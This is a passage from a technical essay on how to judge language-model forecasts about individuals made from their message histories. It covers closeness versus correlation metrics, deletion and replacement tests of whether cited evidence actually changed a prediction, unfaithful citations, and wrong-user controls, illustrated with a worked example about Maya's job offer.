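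The two errors on support could have other explanations. The participant who reported 0 may have forgotten the friends' messages or not thought of them as help. The participant who reported 3.2 may have received support in public posts or on another platform, neither of which was included in the models' input.

Psychology has better evidence for the general point about feelings. In *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support*, Haber, Cohen and colleagues (2007) combined 23 sources that measured both the support people received and the support they perceived. They found an average correlation of 0.35, so either measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers* reports a higher correlation of 0.43 from ten studies. Even a perfect count of supportive messages would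 probably leave most of the variation in felt support unexplained.

The sentence codes provide little evidence that inferring feelings caused the errors. Sentences that infer a feeling beyond the evidence make up 0.76% of the codes in the higher-error traces and 0.69% in the lower-error ones. The difference is larger for sentences that check an earlier step, which make up 21.0% of the codes in the higher-error traces and 26.4% in the lower-error ones. The small percentages don't rule out the explanation, because a single bad inference can decide a score, but the evidence for it comes from close readings of selected traces.

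Ding and colleagues also chose traces by their error, so the sample can't show how common each fault is among all the predictions. A low error doesn't mean a conclusion was well supported, since all the correct but unsupported answers in Xu and colleagues' study would have counted as low-error.

Models sometimes assumed that what participants didn't mention didn't apply to them. One model searched a participant's messages for signs that social media caused anxiety, withdrawal or avoidance of other activities. It found no explicit link, so it scored all three questions 0 and predicted an overall score of 0, but the participant had reported 3.33 out of 4. In another trace, the model found no message connecting social media with poor sleep and gave 0 for sleep interference. On the comparison questionnaire, models took the lack of explicit comparisons as a sign that participants didn't compare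 themselves with others.

### When silence is evidence

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict rule that a missing item justifies the answer "no" only if the record is complete and covers the whole question. For example, if somebody asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, the official index of all the titles can justify a "no". The top twenty search results can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track alone.

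The researchers built 2,500 pairs of cases in which the question and the listed facts were the same and only the coverage of the record differed. They tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. With a simple prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37.2%, 40.8% and 76.0%, respectively, of the cases where the record didn't cover the question. Explaining the rule reduced these rates to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%. Also telling the models to prefer "unknown" reduced the rates again, but all three then failed more often to answer "no" when the record justified it.

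The models had the most trouble when the type of source only implied that the record was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in at most 27.9% of these cases. A month of Instagram messages is this kind of record. A reader has to infer that the participant also talks to people at school, uses other apps and keeps some things private.

The strict rule suits questions that need a definite answer, but a person's silence about something can still change a forecast. The size of the change depends on how likely the person was to mention the thing if it were true. Suppose Maya's history contains nothing about looking for a flat in the new city. If 80% of people who will accept such a job would have mentioned flats by now, compared with 10% of those who will decline, her silence lowers the forecast that she will accept from 0.30 to 0.09. If the figures are 15%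 and 5%, the forecast falls only to 0.28. A model would be justified in treating every silence as a no only if people wrote down nearly everything.

The difficulty of proving a negative also affects Xu and colleagues' results. To show that a symptom was absent, a transcript had to rule out every relevant part of it. No case in their combined reference met this standard, so any correct answer of "no symptom" counted as unsupported. This can't explain the whole gap, because sufficient evidence was also missing in 76.0% of the cases where the person's score showed the symptom.

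### Closeness and differences between people

Predictions made from base rates can be accurate without telling people apart. *Participant differentiation* is the extent to which predictions preserve who scores higher and who scores lower, and not only the typical level. Ding and colleagues measured it alongside closeness. Four of their measures matter here:

- *Score closeness* is 1 − |predicted − reported| ÷ (largest possible error), averaged over participants.
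- *Correlation*, or *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people with higher reported scores tend to receive higher predictions. It ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.
- *Concordance* reaches 1 only if every prediction equals the reported score. With *m* for a mean, *s* for a standard deviation, and subscripts for predicted and reported scores, it is 2*r**s*ₚ*s*ᵣ ÷ (*s*ₚ² + *s*ᵣ² + (*m*ₚ − *m*ᵣ)²).
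- The *ratio of standard deviations* is *s*ₚ ÷ *s*ᵣ. A value below 1 means that the predictions are more alike than the people are.

An invented example with five people and a scale from 1 to 5 shows how these measures can disagree.

| | Reported score | Narrow guesses | Always 3 | One point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cleo | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
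| Dev | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Eli | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Closeness** | | 81% | 85% | 75% |
| **Correlation** | | −0.30 | undefined | 1.00 |
| **Concordance** | | −0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Ratio of standard deviations** | | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |

Guessing 3 for everybody gives the best closeness but doesn't distinguish between the five people. Predictions that are always one point too low have the worst closeness, even though they put everyone in the right order.

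Ding and colleagues' results for overall scores, with the search by probe, show the same disagreement.

| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation | Concordance | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Negative peer experiences | 91.6% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Sleep | 73.9% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
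| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Comparison with others | 83.3% | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Support from friends | 69.4% | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| Problematic social media use | 74.0% | −0.23 | −0.12 | 0.55 |

The results on the social-comparison scale give no sign that the models could distinguish people who compare themselves with others more from those who do so less. The closeness of 83.3%, slightly better than that for communication about mental health, means that predictions missed the reported score by an average of 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the predictions varied less than half as much as the participants' scores and correlated with them at −0.14. With 78 participants, chance alone often produces a correlation of this size, so the models probably did not rank people backwards.

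Choosing a method by closeness could make this problem worse. Switching from the search by question to the search by probe raised closeness on this scale from 79.9% to 83.3%, while the correlation fell from 0.11 to −0.14.

Ding and colleagues don't report how well a constant guess would have scored, so their closeness figures are hard to interpret. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for example, reports an accuracy of 0.748 for simulated survey respondents, also measured by closeness, but random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers was only 0.197. Models in the Instagram study predicted 84.6% of individual discrimination answers exactly, but this figure is also hard to interpret because the questions were yes-or-no and most participants may have answered no. The correlation of 0.31 is better evidence that the models got some information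 about discrimination from the messages.

Models' predictions often vary less than people's answers. Ahn and colleagues found that in three of their four datasets, the typical spread of a model's predictions for a question was between 49% and 63% of the spread of people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports a related pattern for personality scores predicted from Facebook posts. The models did better with people near the middle of the range, and often predicted middling scores for people whose scores were very high or low. Average results hide this failure because most people are near the middle.

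Predictions with a narrow spread can still preserve some of the ranking. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), a model's ratings of counselling sessions had a standard deviation of 0.44, against 0.99 for the experts' ratings, but still tended to be higher for sessions that the experts rated higher. A wide spread doesn't guarantee good differentiation either. Ahn and colleagues found that after a model was trained further on people's survey answers, its spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it captured less of how individuals differed on particular questions. The ratio of standard deviations is therefore only useful together with a correlation.

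### Questionnaire answers as the yardstick

All these measures treat the participant's own answers as the truth. There may be no better measure of a feeling, but people's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and only 61.2% of the variation in individual differences was stable. If the rest is noise, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.78 on those questions. The maximum could be higher in Ding and colleagues' study, because their overall scores average several answers and may be more stable. A correlation of 0.38 is still somewhat more impressive compared with a realistic maximum than with 1.

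For events, the messages may sometimes be a better record than the questionnaire. The participant for whom a model predicted 3.5 on communication about mental health had answered "never" to all four questions. One of these was about how often the participant communicates with friends about the friends' mental health challenges. According to the trace, the messages included replies to friends' disclosures. If the trace is accurate, "never" was the wrong answer to that question, and part of the error attributed to the model came from the participant's answer. But the messages might have been jokes, or the model might have misread who wrote them. No researcher read the messages, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is correct.

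## Whether the evidence changed the prediction

Deleting the message about Maya's mother, which the trace cites, raises the predicted probability that Maya will take the job only from 0.18 to 0.19. Deleting the message about rent, which the trace doesn't mention, raises it from 0.18 to 0.29.

A test of *causal use* measures whether the prediction depends on the evidence. A tester can delete a piece of evidence, mask it with a placeholder, replace it or insert something new, and then see how much the prediction changes.

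*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source *corroborative* if it supports a statement and *contributive* if it caused the model to write that statement. A message that the model misread can be contributive without being corroborative. If Maya joked that she would never leave her favourite bakery and the model took her seriously, only a test of causal use would show that the message affected the prediction.

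### Removing the cited evidence, or everything else

Two standard measures date from 2019. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the text that justifies each answer, and proposed ways to check whether a model relied on the text that it selected. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its own prediction when it sees the full input *x*, and let *r* be the selected evidence:

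*comprehensiveness* = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

*sufficiency* = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model became much less confident without the evidence, and a negative value means that it became more confident. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means that the model is nearly as confident with the evidence alone as it was originally. A low score doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient in the legal sense, since a model can be just as confident from one irrelevant message.

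Maya's model gives a probability of 0.82 that she will decline the job. Suppose two more runs, each with only one of the messages, give 0.71 and 0.81.

| Evidence | Probability of declining without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of declining with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message about her mother | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Message about rent | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

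By both measures, the model relied on the rent.

Removing any text can affect a model's prediction, so DeYoung and colleagues also reported scores for words picked at random. On film reviews, their best method for finding influential words had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. On articles about medical trials, one method picked words that agreed fairly well with the passages people had marked (0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for random words), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The classifier was weak, so it may not have relied much on any words, but people would have found the method's selections convincing.

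### Deleting and replacing

Deleting a message can change the meaning of the ones that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text saying that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. A deletion can also leave a topic unmentioned, and models sometimes treat that absence as evidence. Masking the message instead shows that something was removed, but masked text is rare in training data.

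Replacing the evidence keeps the input natural. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers. The researchers then kept the facts of each case but replaced the authority with an unrelated one, such as replacing the European Convention on Human Rights article on private life with the one on torture. The verdict changed 30.0% to 76.7% of the time on cases from two courts, depending on the model and the court, and 43.3% to 50.0% of the time on confidentiality agreements.

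A model can be right to keep its verdict, because the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 12 of 30 contract cases in which the two correct answers differed. A model that applied each clause correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models tested did so in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. Some of the shortfall could be error, since a model can rely on a clause and still misapply it. With so few cases, the exact percentages also mean little.

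### Why an irrelevant deletion is necessary

An edit can change a model's answer through its wording rather than its content. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the legal question without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. Replacing the authority in the same set of cases changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, but sensitivity to wording could explain a fair part of those changes.

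Forecasts can vary between runs even without an edit, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose Maya's forecast varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is far too large to detect an effect of 0.01 and barely small enough to detect one of 0.11. Averaging 25 runs of each version reduces it to about 0.011, and averaging 128 reduces it to 0.005, where an effect of 0.01 would start to be detectable.

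Averaging doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and gave them to eight models. For each question *i*, they computed

Δ*ᵢ* = (share of answers correct with the made-up words) − (share correct without them),

using 20 answers for each share. The average of Δ*ᵢ* over all questions is the change in overall accuracy. The average of its absolute value, which they call *instability*, also counts changes that cancel out.

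The two averages differ a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while its instability was 4.6 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by an average of 26.2 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and its instability was at most 4.9 points. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of one set of science questions.

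Absolute differences between noisy measurements are positive even when nothing has changed, so Zhang and colleagues had to separate instability from chance. They repeatedly drew both groups of answers from the runs without made-up words, computed the instability between these groups, and subtracted it to get the figures above.

Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. Low-level reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, so forecasters that write reasoning traces are probably steadier, but more reasoning didn't eliminate the problem. The changes in one model were uncorrelated with those in another, so nobody could have listed the vulnerable questions in advance. A model's answers changed somewhat more on questions it was initially unsure about, which is worrying for forecasts about people.

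Zhang and colleagues added text to questions with known answers, whereas a tester here deletes a message from a personal history, so the size of the effect may differ. Deleting an irrelevant message could still change the prediction. The tester can easily check this by deleting messages that have no bearing on the question but are similar in length and position to the one being tested. Suppose someone does this with ten of Maya's messages, about films, recipes and the like, and averages 25 runs for each version.

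| Deleted message | Average forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | – |
| About her mother | 0.19 | +0.01 |
| About rent | 0.29 | +0.11 |
| Each of ten unrelated messages | 0.16 to 0.21 | −0.02 to +0.03 |

The rent message clearly affects the prediction. The message about her mother has no more effect than a recipe, so the test gives no evidence that the model used it.

The comparison has to be stricter if the tester searches many messages for influential ones. If the shifts in the forecast from irrelevant deletions have a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of 1,000 such shifts will be about 0.03 by chance. A message that stands out therefore needs a second test with fresh runs.

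### Redundant and interacting messages

A deletion can also have no effect because the same information appears elsewhere. In another of their tests, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the court's text unchanged. The models' answers changed in at most 21.7% of cases. The researchers point out that the surrounding text may already have contained everything the models needed, in which case the test can't show whether the models ignored the name.

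People repeat themselves in their messages, so this problem is likely to be common in personal histories. Suppose Maya complains about rent in two messages, and either one alone is enough to lower the forecast. Deleting either message leaves the forecast at 0.18, but deleting both raises it to 0.29. A tester who deletes one message at a time would conclude that the complaints made no difference.

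*One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which studied documents that state a fact on more than one page, defines a measure of how often this happens:

Δ_red = *P*(correct with one copy masked, and wrong with all copies masked | correct with nothing masked)

This is the share of correct answers that depend on a fact even though masking one copy of it doesn't reveal the dependence. To use this measure, the tester must find every copy, and some may not look like copies. For example, an assistant's summary of an earlier conversation can still contain a fact after the tester has deleted the original message. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of attribution across many turns of conversation, describes the corresponding mistake, in which a method finds the nearby summary but misses the original source.

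Some messages may also matter only in combination. Maya might write in one message that her sister is moving to the new city, and in another that she would follow her sister anywhere. If neither message changes the forecast alone but together they raise it by 0.10, deleting either one removes the whole 0.10. The two effects measured this way add up to 0.20, twice the messages' combined effect, so they can't be treated as shares of a total.

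### Estimating many effects at once

Deleting every message in turn takes as many runs as there are messages, and deleting every possible combination is out of the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead delete random combinations and fit a simple model to the results:

1. Split the context into *d* pieces, such as sentences, and toss a coin for each piece to decide whether to keep it.
2. Compute the probability *f* that the language model would write its original response after reading only the pieces kept.
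3. Repeat this *n* times, and fit the equation ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w_d v_d*, where *vᵢ* is 1 if piece *i* was present and 0 if not.

The weight *wᵢ* is the estimated effect of piece *i*. The fitting procedure favours weights of exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few pieces matter, so the method needs few runs. If *k* pieces matter, the number of runs required grows roughly as *k* log *d*. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. With two small models from 2024, the method found influential sentences at least as well as the simpler methods it was compared with.

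For a forecast about a person, a tester could fit the log-odds of the forecast instead of the probability of the wording. On that scale, the message about Maya's mother has a weight of about −0.07, and the message about rent has a weight of about −0.62.

Random deletion copes somewhat better with redundancy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the forecast is fitted without converting it to log-odds. Each of the two rent messages then gets credit for half of the 0.11, because it makes a difference only in the half of the runs that lack the other. But the credit halves again with every further copy. With five rent messages, each matters in only one run in sixteen and gets credit for about 0.007, which the fitting procedure may round down to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to have trouble with repeated information. They recommend leaving a few random deletions out of the fit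 and checking whether the weights predict the effects of those deletions.

The method also needs the probability of a fixed response, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that many commercial services don't provide this. The alternative is to collect forecasts repeatedly. With 32 random deletions and 25 runs of each, testing one forecast about one person takes 800 runs.

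More recent work has looked for estimates that need less computation or have a firmer theoretical basis. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the effect of removing each piece separately. The estimates are provably accurate if the model has a property called stability. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. This guarantee does not solve the problem of redundancy, because the effect of removing either of Maya's two rent messages alone is zero, even when estimated accurately.

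*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to separate the context's effect on a response from the effect of the model's prior knowledge. The method scores each piece of context by how much the log-probability of the response falls when that piece is removed. It keeps the positive scores, divides each by their sum, and credits the context if any of the *k* pieces has a share of at least 1/*k*. If any score is positive, at least one piece will reach that share. The method would therefore credit one of Maya's messages even if the largest effect in her history were no bigger than noise, so a tester would also need to report the size of the effects.

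### When the trace repeats the evidence

Long traces make attribution harder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context states the year of birth. If a tester deletes the year from the context but leaves the model's first sentence in place, the model can still work out the age from that sentence, so the context appears to have contributed nothing.

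A reasoning trace can contain hundreds of steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that in models that reason about images, the final answer appeared to depend strongly on the trace and only weakly on the image from which the trace had drawn its information. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this indirect influence by building a network in which part of the prompt can affect the answer through the text the model writes in between.

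In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure the links by deletion. They split the input and the trace into units, remove one unit at a time, and measure how much less likely each later unit becomes. A linear fit to the results gives a table of each unit's effect on every later one. For Maya, such a table might show that the rent message made a sentence about money more likely, and that this sentence made the final figure more likely. An extended version also removes random pairs of units. On five datasets and four open reasoning models, the method predicted the effects of deletions better than its main competitor.

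In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate deletions. They run the model's calculation once on the original input and once with all the context under study masked, while holding the trace and answer fixed. If *F* is the log-probability of that fixed text, the quantity to explain is

Δ*F* = *F*(original input) − *F*(masked input).

A single backward pass through the calculation then divides Δ*F* among the words of the context. The shares can be positive or negative, and they add up to exactly Δ*F*. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, an open model, words that the method ranked highly had more influence than those chosen by six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The method did worse than an earlier one on tasks that asked for several unrelated facts at once.

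Both methods explain a fixed piece of text, which is different from explaining a forecast. Maya's trace quotes the message about her mother. The quotation would be very unlikely without that message, so the message would probably get a high score for the trace as a whole, even though the forecast barely depends on it. Scoring only the final figure could give the rent message too low a score, because the fixed trace may already contain conclusions the model drew from it.

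To find out how much a message changed a forecast, the tester has to let the model write a new trace. All the forecasts in Maya's example come from such complete reruns. Wei and colleagues point out that resampling traces takes much more compute than their method, so a sensible compromise is to score thousands of messages by attribution and then rerun the model without the few that score highest.

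### Correct citations to unused sources

Before Abbas and colleagues' study, researchers had already distinguished citations that merely support a claim from faithful ones, which also influenced the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) derive two tests from this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its answer or how it reaches it. If adding irrelevant material leaves the answer unchanged, the citation should stay the same too.

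They ran the second test on Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short statements, mostly two to four tokens long, from the model's answers and appended each one to a document that the model hadn't cited for it. Among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

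These rates have no baseline, but Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with one on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered each question from five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence in its answer and added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited. They ran the model again and checked whether the matching sentence now cited that passage.

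In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

The control is a run without the planted words, and the effect of planting is the difference:

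*attributable rate* = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

| Dataset | Source of passages | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
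| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The researchers' summary figure of one in seven fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets. Across all three, the total is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

The zeros follow from the design. The researchers chose passages that the model had not cited for the sentence and ran the model without randomness, so removing the planted words reproduces the original answer.

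The control mattered much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which is therefore not evidence of careless citation. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence in question, the attributable rates were 10.6% to 19.7%. Some of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents may also be citations that the model would have made without planting.

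Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. This training didn't make their citations more faithful. Across the twelve comparisons, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse. On the web pages, R-Search followed the planted words 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the original model.

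The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. On the web pages, a seven-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was 2.9%. The agents also had to answer from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as a sign that the model attached its source after writing the answer. They acknowledge that the model could instead be clumsily following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often each explanation applies.

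Even if the model did match words, the article about Heath Ledger was present in both runs and could have produced the answer in both, with the model choosing the citation separately. The change in citation shows that the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the article. To find out whether it did, someone would have to alter the article and see whether the answer changes, as Abbas and colleagues did when they replaced facts in cited passages.

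A citation that doesn't change also doesn't prove that the model used the source, because a model that answers from memory may keep citing the passage that best matches its answer. The 14.0% on Natural Questions therefore measures how easily four words can redirect a citation. The share of citations that point to unused sources could be higher or lower.

The control is also incomplete, because a run with no planted words doesn't show whether four unrelated words would have moved the citation. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this is worth checking. Khan and Bhuyan have some indirect evidence that the words themselves mattered. When they swapped in a passage from a different question without planting anything, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But they didn't plant unrelated words in the relevant passages, where citations moved most often.

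*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that judging whether a citation is faithful requires looking inside the model, because the text can be identical whether the model used the document or its memory. This is true of a single answer, but running the model again on an altered document can show which one it used without access to its internals, at least when the altered fact appears nowhere else.

These citation tests used encyclopedia articles and web pages, not personal histories. The rates differed about fivefold between the two kinds of text, so we can't assume that any of them applies to private messages. A model that ignores the text it is given may still have learned in training who played the Joker, but it learned nothing about Maya, so without her messages it would have to rely on what people in her position usually do. A tester could still plant a few words about Maya's mother in an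 unrelated message and check whether the model cites that message instead. That would show how the model chooses its citations. To find out whether what Maya wrote about her mother affects the forecast, the tester would have to delete it everywhere it appears and see whether the forecast changes.

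## Whether the effect is specific to this person

Maya's full history lowers the model's forecast from 0.30 to 0.18, a shift of 0.12. If the tester replaces Maya's history with a similar person's but still asks about Maya, the forecast is 0.20, a shift of 0.10. So most of the shift also happens with someone else's messages.

A *wrong-user control* gives the model the history of another person, the *donor*. Researchers usually run it on many people whose outcomes they know. They ask the same questions with each person's own history and with a donor's, and measure how far accuracy falls after the swap. A large fall doesn't prove that the model uses something specific to the person, because the two histories differ in topic as well as in owner. Maya writes about her mother, her team and rent. If a randomly chosen donor writes about football and recipes, the swap removes nearly everything relevant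 to a job offer. The forecast would change even if the model treated all messages about rent alike, whoever wrote them.

A similar donor reduces this problem, but the remaining 0.02 still doesn't cleanly measure how much it matters that the history is Maya's. A difference of 0.02 could be noise, even if each forecast averages 25 runs. Another similar donor might have given 0.15 or 0.26. The two histories might also lower the forecast for unrelated reasons, which would make their close agreement a coincidence.

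The 0.10 also reflects something about Maya. Deleting her message about rent raises her forecast by 0.11, so the model uses that message. If the donor writes about rent in much the same way, the donor's history contains a fact that is also true of Maya. A forecast can depend heavily on a fact about her that is also true of many other people.

### Strangers, similar people and composites

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the wrong-user penalty remains as the donor's history gets closer to the person's own. A model assigned a news article to one of 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same person's history. The test had 1,605 articles and 323 people. Always choosing the most common category scores 0.476.

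The language model, Qwen2.5-3B, stayed fixed. The researchers trained an add-on that compresses the six articles into eight lists of numbers for the model to use alongside the new article. They trained it three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Then they changed only the history:

- **Random person.** Everyone receives the history of someone picked at random.
- **Similar person.** An algorithm assigns everyone another person's history so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
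- **Composite.** Six articles by various other people are chosen so that their average content resembles that of the person's own six.
- **Category-matched composite.** Each substitute article must also have the same category as the one it replaces.

Similarity here is the cosine between numerical summaries of the text, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It averaged 0.834 for random pairs, 0.900 for similar people, 0.948 for the composites, and 0.941 for the category-matched composites.

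The researchers also masked the history, supplied only the names of the six categories, and trained a separate system that never had a history.

| What the system receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own history | 0.794 |
| Category-matched composite | 0.784 |
| Composite | 0.782 |
| No history, in a system trained without histories | 0.771 |
| Only the categories of the person's own articles | 0.767 |
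| A similar person's history | 0.758 |
| Masked history, in a system trained with histories | 0.745 |
| A random person's history | 0.692 |
| Only the categories of a random person's articles | 0.680 |

The system does 10.1 percentage points worse with a random person's history in place of the person's own. Most of that drop comes from the harm of a misleading history, because the system with a random history also does 7.9 points worse than the one trained without any. The drop therefore overstates the benefit of the person's own history, which is only 2.3 points. The drop also depends on how different the two people are, falling unevenly from 14.3 points in the least similar sixth of pairs to 2.7 in the most similar.

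The category names alone reproduce 8.7 of the 10.1 points (86%) between a person's own history and a random one. The system wasn't simply choosing the most frequent category in the history, because that rule scores only 0.436. Still, the history helped mainly when it contained the right category. In those 850 cases, the person's own history was 9.7 points better than a masked one, and in the other 755 it was 0.7 points worse. When only the similar person's history contained the right category, that history was 4.6 points better than the person's own.

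The 86% means that most of the gap comes from information that many other people's histories would also supply. The history is still relevant to its owner, because a habit of writing about politics is a fact about a person.

The system did 0.9 points better with the person's own history than with the category-matched composite. One method gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8, and another, based on the three training runs, gives −0.3 to 2.1. Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the person's identity. Composites combined articles from 5.8 people on average, while a real history has one author's style and some coherence, either of which could help the system.

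Replacing one or two of the six articles with a random person's articles lowered the score by less than 0.2 points, while replacing all six lowered it by 10.1. A test that swaps a single item could therefore miss most of the effect, just as a test that deletes one of several redundant messages can.

### Why masking overstates the gain

Predictions from the person's own history score 4.8 points higher than predictions from a masked history, but only 2.3 points higher than the separately trained system's. The gaps differ even though both comparisons are between having a history and not having one.

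The system that always had a history in training learned to rely on it and never practiced classifying an article without one. Part of the fall in accuracy under masking comes from this lack of practice. The system trained without histories had to learn as much as it could from the article itself, and it scored 2.6 points higher than the masked one. Masking therefore measures how much a particular system depends on histories. To measure how much the histories add, researchers need to compare the unmasked system with one trained without them. A similar problem inflated the apparent gain in Gupta's study of shoppers' ratings.

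The same caution applies to Maya's starting forecast of 0.30. A general-purpose model may forecast poorly when it has no messages, so part of the 0.12 shift could come from correcting a bad guess.

### People the system has already seen

Of the 323 people in the main test, 314 also had earlier articles in the training data. The system could therefore have learned which categories these people's articles usually belong to, and used the history mainly to recognise the person. Predicting each person's most frequent category in the training data would score 0.675.

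To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the people into two halves, trained new systems on one half at a time and tested each system on both halves. The table gives the advantage of a person's own history in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Own history compared with | People seen in training | New people |
|---|---|---|
| A random person's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
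| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A similar person's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Category-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new people, the experiment gives no clear evidence that their own history is better than a similar person's. The difference is 0.65 points, and its interval includes both zero and a modest benefit of two points. Swapping in a random person's history still lowers the score by 7.9 points, so a researcher who ran only that test would have reported a large personal effect. The researchers didn't train a system without histories on each half, so the comparison with masking may again overstate the gain.

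In another experiment, the researchers trained the system with each person's history replaced by that of a similar person, always the same one. Accuracy was 0.789, nearly as high as the 0.794 with people's own histories. When the researchers then supplied people's own histories to the system trained on the replacements, accuracy fell to 0.761. One would expect this if the system used the history partly to identify the person, though it might also have learned something from the kind of articles in the similar person's history.

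A small experiment on tagging films supports the same conclusion. For people new to the system, accuracy was 0.500 with their own history, 0.501 with a similar person's, 0.496 with a random person's and 0.451 with the history masked. Having some history helped, but it made almost no difference whose it was. The researchers trained only one system for this experiment and did not compare it with one trained without histories.

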